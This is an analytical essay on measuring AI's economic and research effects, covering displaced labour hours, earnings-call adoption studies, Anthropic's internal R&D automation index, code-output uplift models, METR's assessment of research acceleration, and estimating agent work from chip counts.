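The last row treats the department as a contractor whose clients' customer numbers rose by 10%, in line with the business. The clients pay nothing extra when customers ask more questions, so the 16,000 additional tickets don't raise revenue. The 7% is then close to what the contractor saves. Without the agent, the month would have cost it $528,000 in wages, compared with $495,000 with the agent. The displaced hours are still 9%, so the 26% rise in productivity doesn't measure the share of work the agent replaced.

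Price changes also cause a problem. If the agent's price halves and the department uses it twice as much, spending stays at $15,000. A statistician who doesn't adjust for the price would record no growth in purchased services and attribute any additional output to the department's productivity. The same error occurs if a new model costs the same but makes fewer mistakes. Correcting for this requires a price index for a unit of AI work of constant quality, which is harder to construct than a price per token.

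The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has so far found no break in the growth of US total factor productivity. In May 2026, it classified the evidence of AI-driven economic transformation as absent in seven of its twelve indicators, mild in three and strong in two. One of the strong indicators is the rising share of income that goes to capital. That share was rising long before AI agents existed, so its continued rise is weak evidence that agents are replacing labour.

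Executives also forecast modest changes. They expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and lower headcounts by 1.2% (Atlanta Fed, 2026). If productivity means output per worker, output would rise by about 1%. Firms would then be using more than half of the gain to employ fewer people rather than to produce more.

### What listed companies' accounts show

Listed companies publish their revenue and headcount, but seldom what they spend on AI. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, slides presented at a Bank of Finland conference in June, Rice and Guerrini (2026) instead inferred adoption from earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. They searched 340,361 calls from 2010 to 2025 for AI terms, then had a language model judge whether each passage described actual use or investment. For example, "We deployed new AI-driven models" would count,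 but a remark that AI is an attractive opportunity would not. The model agreed with the researchers on 87% of 500 sentences they had labelled by hand.

A company counts as an adopter once its calls have contained such a passage in two consecutive quarters. Rice and Guerrini matched 1,296 adopters to similar companies in the same sector that never adopted and compared their growth for up to three years after adoption. They estimated results separately for the periods before and after ChatGPT's release.

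| Difference in annual growth after adoption | Before the fourth quarter of 2022 | From the fourth quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (not significant) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (marginally significant) |

They interpret the earlier figures as the low part of a "J-curve", in which firms first pay for data, training and new procedures, and productivity falls before it rises. They think the later figures show the start of that rise and AI starting to replace labour.

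The evidence that AI's effect on employment has changed is weaker than it looks. The two employment estimates differ by only about 0.35 points. If they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. The 3-point reversal in revenue per employee is less likely to be chance, but a company can also raise revenue per employee by increasing prices or outsourcing, without AI taking over any of its staff's work.

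What managers tell investors is also an imperfect measure of AI use. By the end of 2025, about 86% of the Chinese companies in the data counted as sustained adopters, compared with 43% in the United States and 32% in Europe. Some of that difference may reflect how companies talk about AI. Many of the passages concern AI in products the company sells, which needn't replace any of its own employees' work. A company already planning to cut staff may also start talking about AI, and matching on past accounts wouldn't reveal such a plan. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that disclosure isn't the same as adoption. When they count only passages that the model classified with high confidence, the estimated fall in employment growth is larger, which suggests that misclassifying companies shrinks the estimate.

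The two studies cover very different firms, which may explain why hiring slowed at these companies while Ramp's heavy AI spenders grew 10%. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, and many had money to expand. Among listed companies, employment growth fell most clearly in medium-sized ones, by 1.9 points a year, and did not change significantly in small or large ones. For comparison, Rice and Guerrini used companies that never adopted AI, while Kharazian and colleagues used firms that adopted later. A firm can also grow while technology replaces some of its work, as Hampole and colleagues found for machine learning.

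A firm can learn more from its own accounts than outsiders can from published ones, if its records are detailed enough. It could record each department's spending on agents separately from other software, including servers and maintenance staff. It would also need the price and number of completed tasks, so that it doesn't mistake a fall in price for a fall in use. With staff hours and output for the same department, it could calculate how much less labour each unit of output takes, though it would still have to estimate how much it would have produced without the agents.

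## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Companies that develop AI also use it in their own research, so unlike an insurer that uses agents to process claims, they can use agents to help build better agents. If agents speed up research at Anthropic, the next version of Claude may arrive sooner and do more of the research after that. The share of AI research that AI does therefore affects how fast its abilities grow, and so how much work agents could take over at every other firm.

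It isn't clear how strong this feedback is. Agents can help choose ideas, design experiments, run them and analyse the results, but experiments need computing power, so a company with faster researchers may just have more ideas than it has the chips to test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that faster research could bring forward dangerous abilities and job losses as well as AI's benefits, and leave institutions less time to adapt. Research on making AI safe might also fall behind, because progress in it is harder to measure.

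For measuring AI's role in AI research, uplift matters more than displaced hours. Uplift is how many times faster people produce results with AI than without it. A company may keep all its researchers, but if AI lets them finish a year's work in six months, its research moves twice as fast.

### What AI companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which they group into experiments, surveys, operational records and facts about the organisation. Ten relate to how much research AI does or could do, and the other four relate only to how well people supervise it.

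| Type | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | AI's scores on research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper | Real projects are longer and have vaguer goals |
| Experiment | AI alone compared with people alone and people using AI | The result depends on the tasks and on the people's skill |
| Experiment | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Better data or larger training runs can also cause the fall |
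| Survey | Researchers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | People misjudge this, and forget tasks they no longer do |
| Survey | AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Researchers may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Operations | Researchers' time by activity, logged by software | The log misses thinking done away from the screen |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
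| Organisation | Computing power by use, including the company's own agents | Efficient models need less power for the same work |
| Organisation | Computing power's share of research spending | Dearer chips and larger training runs also raise it |
| Organisation | Actions that AI may take without approval | Written rules can differ from practice |

Several of these are easy to report, but a single one can be hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on computing power for research and $1 billion on researchers, so computing power makes up 75% of the total. If agents replace half of the researchers at negligible cost, the share rises to 86% (3 ÷ 3.5). If the company instead keeps all its researchers and doubles its spending on computing power to train larger models, the share also rises to 86% (6 ÷ 7). The breakdown of computing power by use would help distinguish the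 two cases, since only the first requires more work from internal agents.

Headcount can be a misleading measure of automation. Chan and colleagues expect researchers to become more valuable until AI can do everything they do, so a company may hire more of them even as it automates most of their tasks.

They also warn that progress may speed up very unevenly as automation increases, because one remaining human task can hold up everything else. If people do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before, however quickly AI does the other 95%. If AI then takes over four of those five percentage points, the limit rises to 100 times. AI's share of the work would rise only from 95% to 99%, so measuring that share could make the most important change look minor.

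Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Tests of AI on research tasks can give earlier warning, but it is hard to use them to predict how much faster a real company will work. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that the companies might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene.

Companies may also divide research into tasks differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. Epoch AI has proposed a list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, that companies and outside researchers could share. They would still have to measure how much of each task AI does.

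### How Anthropic rates its own research

Anthropic published an index of this kind in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company built it in four steps:

1. It sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most detailed level.
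3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without people. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. Leading presumably corresponds to AL4, the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

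In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

The 26% is the share of work that has passed a threshold, so it can rise quickly even if people's hours hardly change. Suppose AI counts as leading a task once people do less than a fifth of it, and that 100 tasks each used to take ten hours by hand. In February, people spend 2.1 hours on each task. By August, they spend 1.9 hours on 26 of them and still spend 2.1 on the rest. The share of tasks that AI leads has risen from zero to 26%, while human hours have fallen by only 2.5%. This example is extreme, but it shows why the company should also publish how many tasks are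 at each level and how many hours people spend on them.

The result also depends on which tasks are counted. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If people lead 100 of a team's tasks, and agents make another 35 worth doing and lead those, AI leads 26% of the 135 tasks even though people still do everything they did before. Anthropic drew its tasks from records made in July, when its staff were already using agents heavily, so its list probably includes some new work of this kind.

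Using Claude as both investigator and grader makes it practical to rate thousands of tasks, but both may make the same mistakes. A separate grader can catch poor reasoning about the evidence but can't make up for missing evidence, and agents leave much fuller records than people do. A researcher who spends two days deciding which experiment to run may leave one Slack message, while the agent that runs it logs every command.

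As with the labels in usage records, modest grading errors could shift the 26% by several points, but they couldn't explain a rise from under 1% unless the grader or the records had also changed. A good check would be to pick a random sample of tasks and have the people who did them rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor these measures with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

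### What eight times as much code means

Code is easier to count than research. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Press reports differ on how much of this code Claude wrote. Tom's Hardware gives more than 80% of merged code, while The Decoder gives over 90% in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If output is eight times what it was, this difference affects whether people write more or less code than before. If Claude writes 80%, people write 1.6 times as much as before (8 × 0.2). If Claude writes 90%, they write 0.8 times as much (8 × 0.1), so AI has replaced some of their typing.

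Neither share measures how much programming work AI has taken over. Anthropic explains that engineers direct and review the code Claude writes, and a count of lines leaves out the time they spend on this. The share also depends on how many lines Claude uses for a given task. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, 80 of its lines are equivalent to 40 of a person's, so an 80% share of the lines is only a 67% share of the functions (40 ÷ 60).

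To get from faster coding to faster work overall, we need to know how much of the job is coding:

uplift = 1 ÷ (share of time on other work + share of time on coding ÷ coding speedup)

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, and that AI makes her eight times faster at coding. The same work now takes 22.5 hours (20 + 20 ÷ 8), so the uplift is 40 ÷ 22.5, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the uplift couldn't exceed 2. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which engineers originally applied to computers. The time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help.

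Human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The calculation assumes that the researcher does the same work as before, only faster. But then her code output would also rise only 1.8 times, not eight. If she still codes for 20 hours a week and produces eight times as much, she is doing different work:

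| Work being compared | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old week's work | 20 + 20 = 40 | 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 | 1.8 |
| Her new week's work | 160 + 20 = 180 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 4.5 |

Her true uplift is somewhere between 1.8 and 4.5. The 1.8 is too low because it leaves out the additional code, while the 4.5 is too high because it counts the time it would take to write that code by hand, and she wouldn't have written most of it if it had taken 140 more hours.

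### Estimating uplift from code output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to narrow this range for Anthropic with a production function, an equation that economists use to calculate output from inputs. The simplest version is called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If code output rises by a factor M and AI doesn't speed up the other work at all, then:

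researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model has a fixed assumption about how well more code can make up for less of the other work. Kwa therefore also tried a more general one, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, can vary. A low σ means that code is of little use without other work to go with it, as a left shoe is without a right one. A high σ means that one can largely replace the other. With g for the speedup in writing code and U for researcher uplift, and for any σ other than 1:

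U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

For each σ, the second equation gives the coding speedup that would produce eight times as much code.

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how useful additional code is, because two effects offset each other. If additional code is of little use, researchers spend less time coding and have more time for everything else, but AI must then be extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speedup is enough if additional code is very useful, because they then code nearly all day. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when output rises about 7.4-fold, close to Anthropic's figure. Kwa also shows that research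 can't require coding and other work in fixed proportions, because code output could then at most double.

The estimate is much more sensitive to two other assumptions. One is the share of time spent coding before AI, which Kwa describes as very uncertain. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. The other is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa considers several reasons why it may not be:

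- AI may speed up routine code more than code in which mistakes are costly. With what Kwa considers reasonable assumptions, this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If that also holds at Anthropic, real output rose 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.
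- People may write code they barely need. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, which they wouldn't have written by hand.
- Researchers may spend more time coding than is useful because they enjoy doing it with AI.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. Nate Rush, also of METR, thinks this puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real output rose only about 2.5 times. The Cobb-Douglas model would then give an uplift of 1.6.

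Kwa's calculation could also be too low, because it includes only AI's help with code. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the 2.8 would become 3.2. Rush's objection is still stronger, because Anthropic could measure how much of its new code is useful but hasn't published the figure.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

In a survey of Anthropic's staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported that AI had raised their output fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research examines what this could mean (Mythos is the Claude model that staff were using). Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic gets as much from its current AI as it would if every technical employee worked four times faster without AI and without getting tired. The speedup would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood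 calls this a fourfold serial labour acceleration and considers it very unlikely.

The respondents may have answered honestly. The researcher in the example could truthfully report that her new week's work would take 4.5 times as long by hand, although that overstates what AI adds to her research. Someone who compares the amount of code rather than its value would report an even larger gain. In May, METR (2026) raised similar problems with the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, including its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

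Even an accurate figure for researchers doesn't tell us how much faster AI improves, because progress also depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suggested a rough model, which Kwa uses:

pace of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Amdahl's law also gave 1.8, but this is a coincidence, since that figure described a researcher and this one describes the whole company's progress. To double the pace, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5.

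Under the model, the fourfold uplift Anthropic described would make progress 2.1 times as fast. But in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering rather than in research judgement. If the model is roughly right, either the fourfold figure was too high or the statement about progress was too cautious. However, the exponents are only a guess. With a labour exponent of 0.4 instead of 0.55, a fourfold uplift would make progress only 1.7 times as fast.

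Progress can also speed up without help from AI. In this model, tripling computing power makes progress 1.6 times as fast (3^0.45), even if researchers work no faster. The rate at which a company's AI models improve therefore partly reflects the chips the company buys.

### METR's assessment

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR directly measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators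 didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The estimate is for tasks with a clear answer or goal. The models may be improving more slowly at work in which somebody first has to decide what the goal should be.

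The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. To measure acceleration, METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the method, and other reasonable choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

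The result also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors.) The scores of internal models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

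Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore judge the benchmark analysis themselves but have to trust METR on much of the rest. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

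The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and internal accounts. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic's risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" would be just as correct for an acceleration of 1.2, so readers learned very little from it. Anthropic could have published the estimate with its range.

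### How much of the acceleration AI caused

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

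METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if a company's pace of improving its models has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than a doubling.

According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that research compute also matters. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that counting these chips separately lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

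Greenblatt's model shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose AI doubles effective research labour and the company also doubles its computing power for research, so that the pace of progress goes from 1 to 2. AI's share of the increase depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Pace | AI's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| AI, but no additional chips | 2^0.55 = 1.46 | 0.46 ÷ 1 = 46% |
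| Additional chips, but no AI | 2^0.45 = 1.37 | (2 − 1.37) ÷ 1 = 63% |
| Neither, because the company bought the chips only to keep up with AI | 1 | (2 − 1) ÷ 1 = 100% |

The first comparison estimates how much AI would have achieved with the old number of chips, and it is the only one of the three that puts AI's share below half. The other two compare the company with itself without AI, which is the usual test for replaced work. To choose between them, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have bought the chips anyway. Its September measures included a breakdown of its computing power for one week in July 2026. The same breakdown for earlier years, together with purchasing plans from before its researchers relied on agents, would make it much clearer which comparison applies.

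## Estimating agents' work from computing power

The chips that AI companies use for research also run the agents that work at other firms. If a chip always did about the same amount of work per hour, anyone who knew how many chips were running could estimate how much work agents do without asking firms about their staff.

This idea appeals to regulators because chips are easy to count. A few companies design nearly all of them, and they sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's reported revenue to estimate how many chips the company has sold. Cloud companies already bill customers for chip time, and model providers bill for tokens, the short words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. A firm would find it harder to dispute these bills than an estimate of how many people it would have hired without AI.

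### From chip-hours to displaced hours

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. Suppose the agent in the imaginary support department uses 50,000 tokens per ticket, counting both what it reads and what it writes. It runs on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the active ones are those it uses for any one token. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the month's work requires:

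operations = tickets × tokens per ticket × 2 × active parameters

30,000 × 50,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^20

A chip that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would need a million seconds, or about 280 hours, to do work that would take people 6,000 hours. A month has 730 hours, so the work would take up less than half of one chip's time for a month.

| Step | Support department | Who has the record | Quality of the figure |
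|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 280 | Cloud company or data centre operator | Logged for billing |
| Operations | 3 × 10^20 | The same, if it measures how busy the chips are | Usually an estimate |
| Tokens | 1.5 billion | Model provider | Logged for billing |
| Completed tasks | 30,000 | The firm | Logged, if the firm's software counts them |
| Human-equivalent hours | 6,000 | The firm | An estimate from how long people used to take |
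| Displaced hours | 1,600 | Nobody | Depends on the counterfactual |

No single organisation has all of these records. Even OpenAI's figures for computing power probably leave out some use of its models, because Microsoft sells access to them from its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that including this use could raise OpenAI's computing total by around 25%. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from this access since April 2026, so the use wouldn't show up in OpenAI's sales either.

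Computing power is no use for the last step, estimating how many of the tickets would have come in without the agent, because the agent uses 280 chip-hours whatever that number is.

### How loose the links are

The earlier steps are uncertain too. The table shows the chip-hours for the same 30,000 tickets if the model is ten times smaller or the agent uses ten times as many tokens.

| Active parameters | 50,000 tokens per ticket | 500,000 tokens per ticket |
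|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 28 hours | 280 hours |
| 100 billion | 280 hours | 2,800 hours |

The same 6,000 human-equivalent hours could therefore require 4% of a chip or nearly four chips. Both variations are plausible. A small model may be good enough for simple tickets, and an agent that searches manuals before it replies can easily read ten times as much. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so Epoch AI could only guess that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters.

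The calculation above also assumes that the chip runs at about 30% of its peak speed, which Epoch AI gives as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for Nvidia's H800. For OpenAI's inference, Epoch assumed a range of 5% to 30%. At 5%, the department would need about 1,700 chip-hours, or more than two chips running all month.

Chips run so far below their peak partly because they spend time waiting for data. A model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its stored notes on the conversation from memory. Longer conversations lengthen the wait. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much text Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second.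 With 128,000 tokens of input, they could produce only 0.5 billion, one-fortieth as many.

Most of that difference comes from leaving out the input. With input tokens included, the totals are about 180 billion and 65 billion a second, less than a threefold difference. But counting all input equally overstates the computing needed, because agents reread the same material at every step and the computer can reuse its earlier calculations. In the agentic coding sessions that *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) used to test chips, more than 95% of lookups for stored results succeeded. Suppose 48,000 of the department's 50,000 tokens per ticket are input, and the computer reuses its results for 95% of that input. It then processes only 4,400 tokens afresh (2,400 of input and 2,000 of output), and the estimate falls from 280 chip-hours to about 25.

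The number of chip-hours also depends on whether the firm shares its chips. A provider can serve hundreds of customers at once, so each time a chip fetches the model's parameters, it uses them for many conversations. If the department ran Kimi K2.6 on its own GB200 chips, it would need three of them just to hold the model in memory. That comes to 2,190 chip-hours a month, even if no customer wrote in.

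### How many workers the chips could match

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* applied this method to a whole company. Epoch estimated that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip researchers commonly use as a unit of computing power. It used this figure and the number of ChatGPT messages to estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

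It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work, and Epoch tried two methods. The first uses the speed at which people think, roughly 380 words a minute. That comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and implies 80 million "digital workers". The second uses METR's tests on software tasks, in which GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. That implies 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. Combining the two, Epoch estimated 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing operations by a guess at how many the human brain performs, gives about 100,000.

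Epoch's central estimate works out to about 15 workers per chip. The rate in the support department example is higher, at about 99 full-time workers per chip, because it assumes that tickets are quick and easy and that the chip is fully used. A regulator who applied that rate to all of OpenAI's chips would get a figure nearly seven times Epoch's.

Other estimates use different definitions of a worker. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimated 6.8 million digital employees for the entire world, slightly fewer than Epoch's figure for OpenAI alone. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based their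 estimate on high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They projected how many chips could be made with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

| Estimate | Chips | Workers | What counts as one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | 7 million | Enough tokens for an eight-hour day of human work |
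| 01.me | The whole world's, early 2026 | 6.8 million | 100 tokens of output a second, 40 hours a week |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's, end of 2027 | 50 million (1 million × 50) | One person's speed of thought |
| Li and Bye, best models | All those made in 2025–2027 | 140 to 700 million | 40 agent hours a week |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same | 8 billion | 40 agent hours a week |

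Li and Bye's figures are the most recent, but they measure agent hours rather than human-equivalent hours. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the chips could run 33 to 171 million of the best agents at once. Li and Bye assume that each agent works nonstop, or 168 hours a week, which equals the hours of 4.2 full-time employees. Li and Bye also point out that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of agents' work varies.

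These estimates also cover only what the chips could do, and customers may not ask for that much work. If only a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Li and Bye calculate that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows even faster or prices fall, many of those agents would go unused.

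### Chips that do other work

Many chips don't run agents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and about $2.7 billion on inference that year, so inference made up about 40% of the combined amount. Converting all of these companies' chips into an equivalent number of workers would therefore give roughly double the result of converting only the chips used for inference.

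The split between research and inference is an imperfect measure of how much work agents do. When Anthropic's own agents write code or run experiments, they may use computing power that the company counts as research. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, also consists largely of running the model, but it produces huge numbers of tokens that nobody uses as work.

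Chips outside the leading AI companies have even more varied uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI divisions of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Social media companies use some of the rest to choose which posts and advertisements people see, which isn't work anyone would have given to an employee.

### Efficiency changes the exchange rate

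Even a regulator who found the right number of human hours per chip-hour would have to keep revising it. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the support department's agent followed this trend, its monthly bill would drop from $15,000 to about $1,150 in a year for handling the same number of tickets. A regulator still using last year's rate to convert spending into work would conclude that 92% of the agent's work had disappeared.

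Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or providers accept lower profits, so this trend doesn't show exactly how much less computing power the work needs. Firms also don't necessarily use less computing power. Many will switch to a better model or have their agents check each answer three times, which may raise the number of operations per ticket.

The chips are changing too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted operations would have underestimated the growth in capacity by a factor of 1.8. If both rates held for three years, the error would reach a factor of 5.5. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore proposes an index that also includes memory and how fast chips exchange data. This should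 make it more reliable to estimate tokens from chips, but it can't show how many tokens a ticket needs or whether a person would have answered it.

### Where the method can work

The method works best at a large AI company because it has records of its chips, its tokens and what its products are for. The company could randomly sample tasks from each product every quarter, measure the tokens used per completed task and ask customers how long the same tasks used to take people. It would set separate rates for simple tickets and long programming jobs, and could update them when it changed models. Spending on computing power is large enough to justify the effort. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

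Outsiders have much less information, but they can estimate the number of chips fairly well, at least for companies that disclose their data centres' power capacity. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power for the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.2 million. This range is much narrower than the 750-fold range for digital workers, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the later steps.

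The number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it uses give a rough ceiling on how many agents it could be running. They don't show which firms the agents work for, or whether the chips are training a model instead of running agents. To find that out, an inspector would need the operator's records of who rented the chips and the tenants' records of what they ran on them.

A country can use the method to see whether its capacity to run agents is growing quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that worldwide computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is far too much for errors in counting chips to explain. But chips inside a country's borders may serve customers anywhere, so a country that hosts many AI data centres might replace very little work with agents. A country with none could still replace a great deal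 of work by using agents that run abroad.

The method is of little use to an ordinary firm, even one that knows exactly how many tokens it uses. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, which means about 2.3 trillion were output. At the 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour from METR's software tests, this is 2.3 to 23 million human-equivalent hours. Meta's employees work about 13.6 million hours a month, so the agents' output could equal 17% to 170% of their hours, before subtracting new work and time spent checking.

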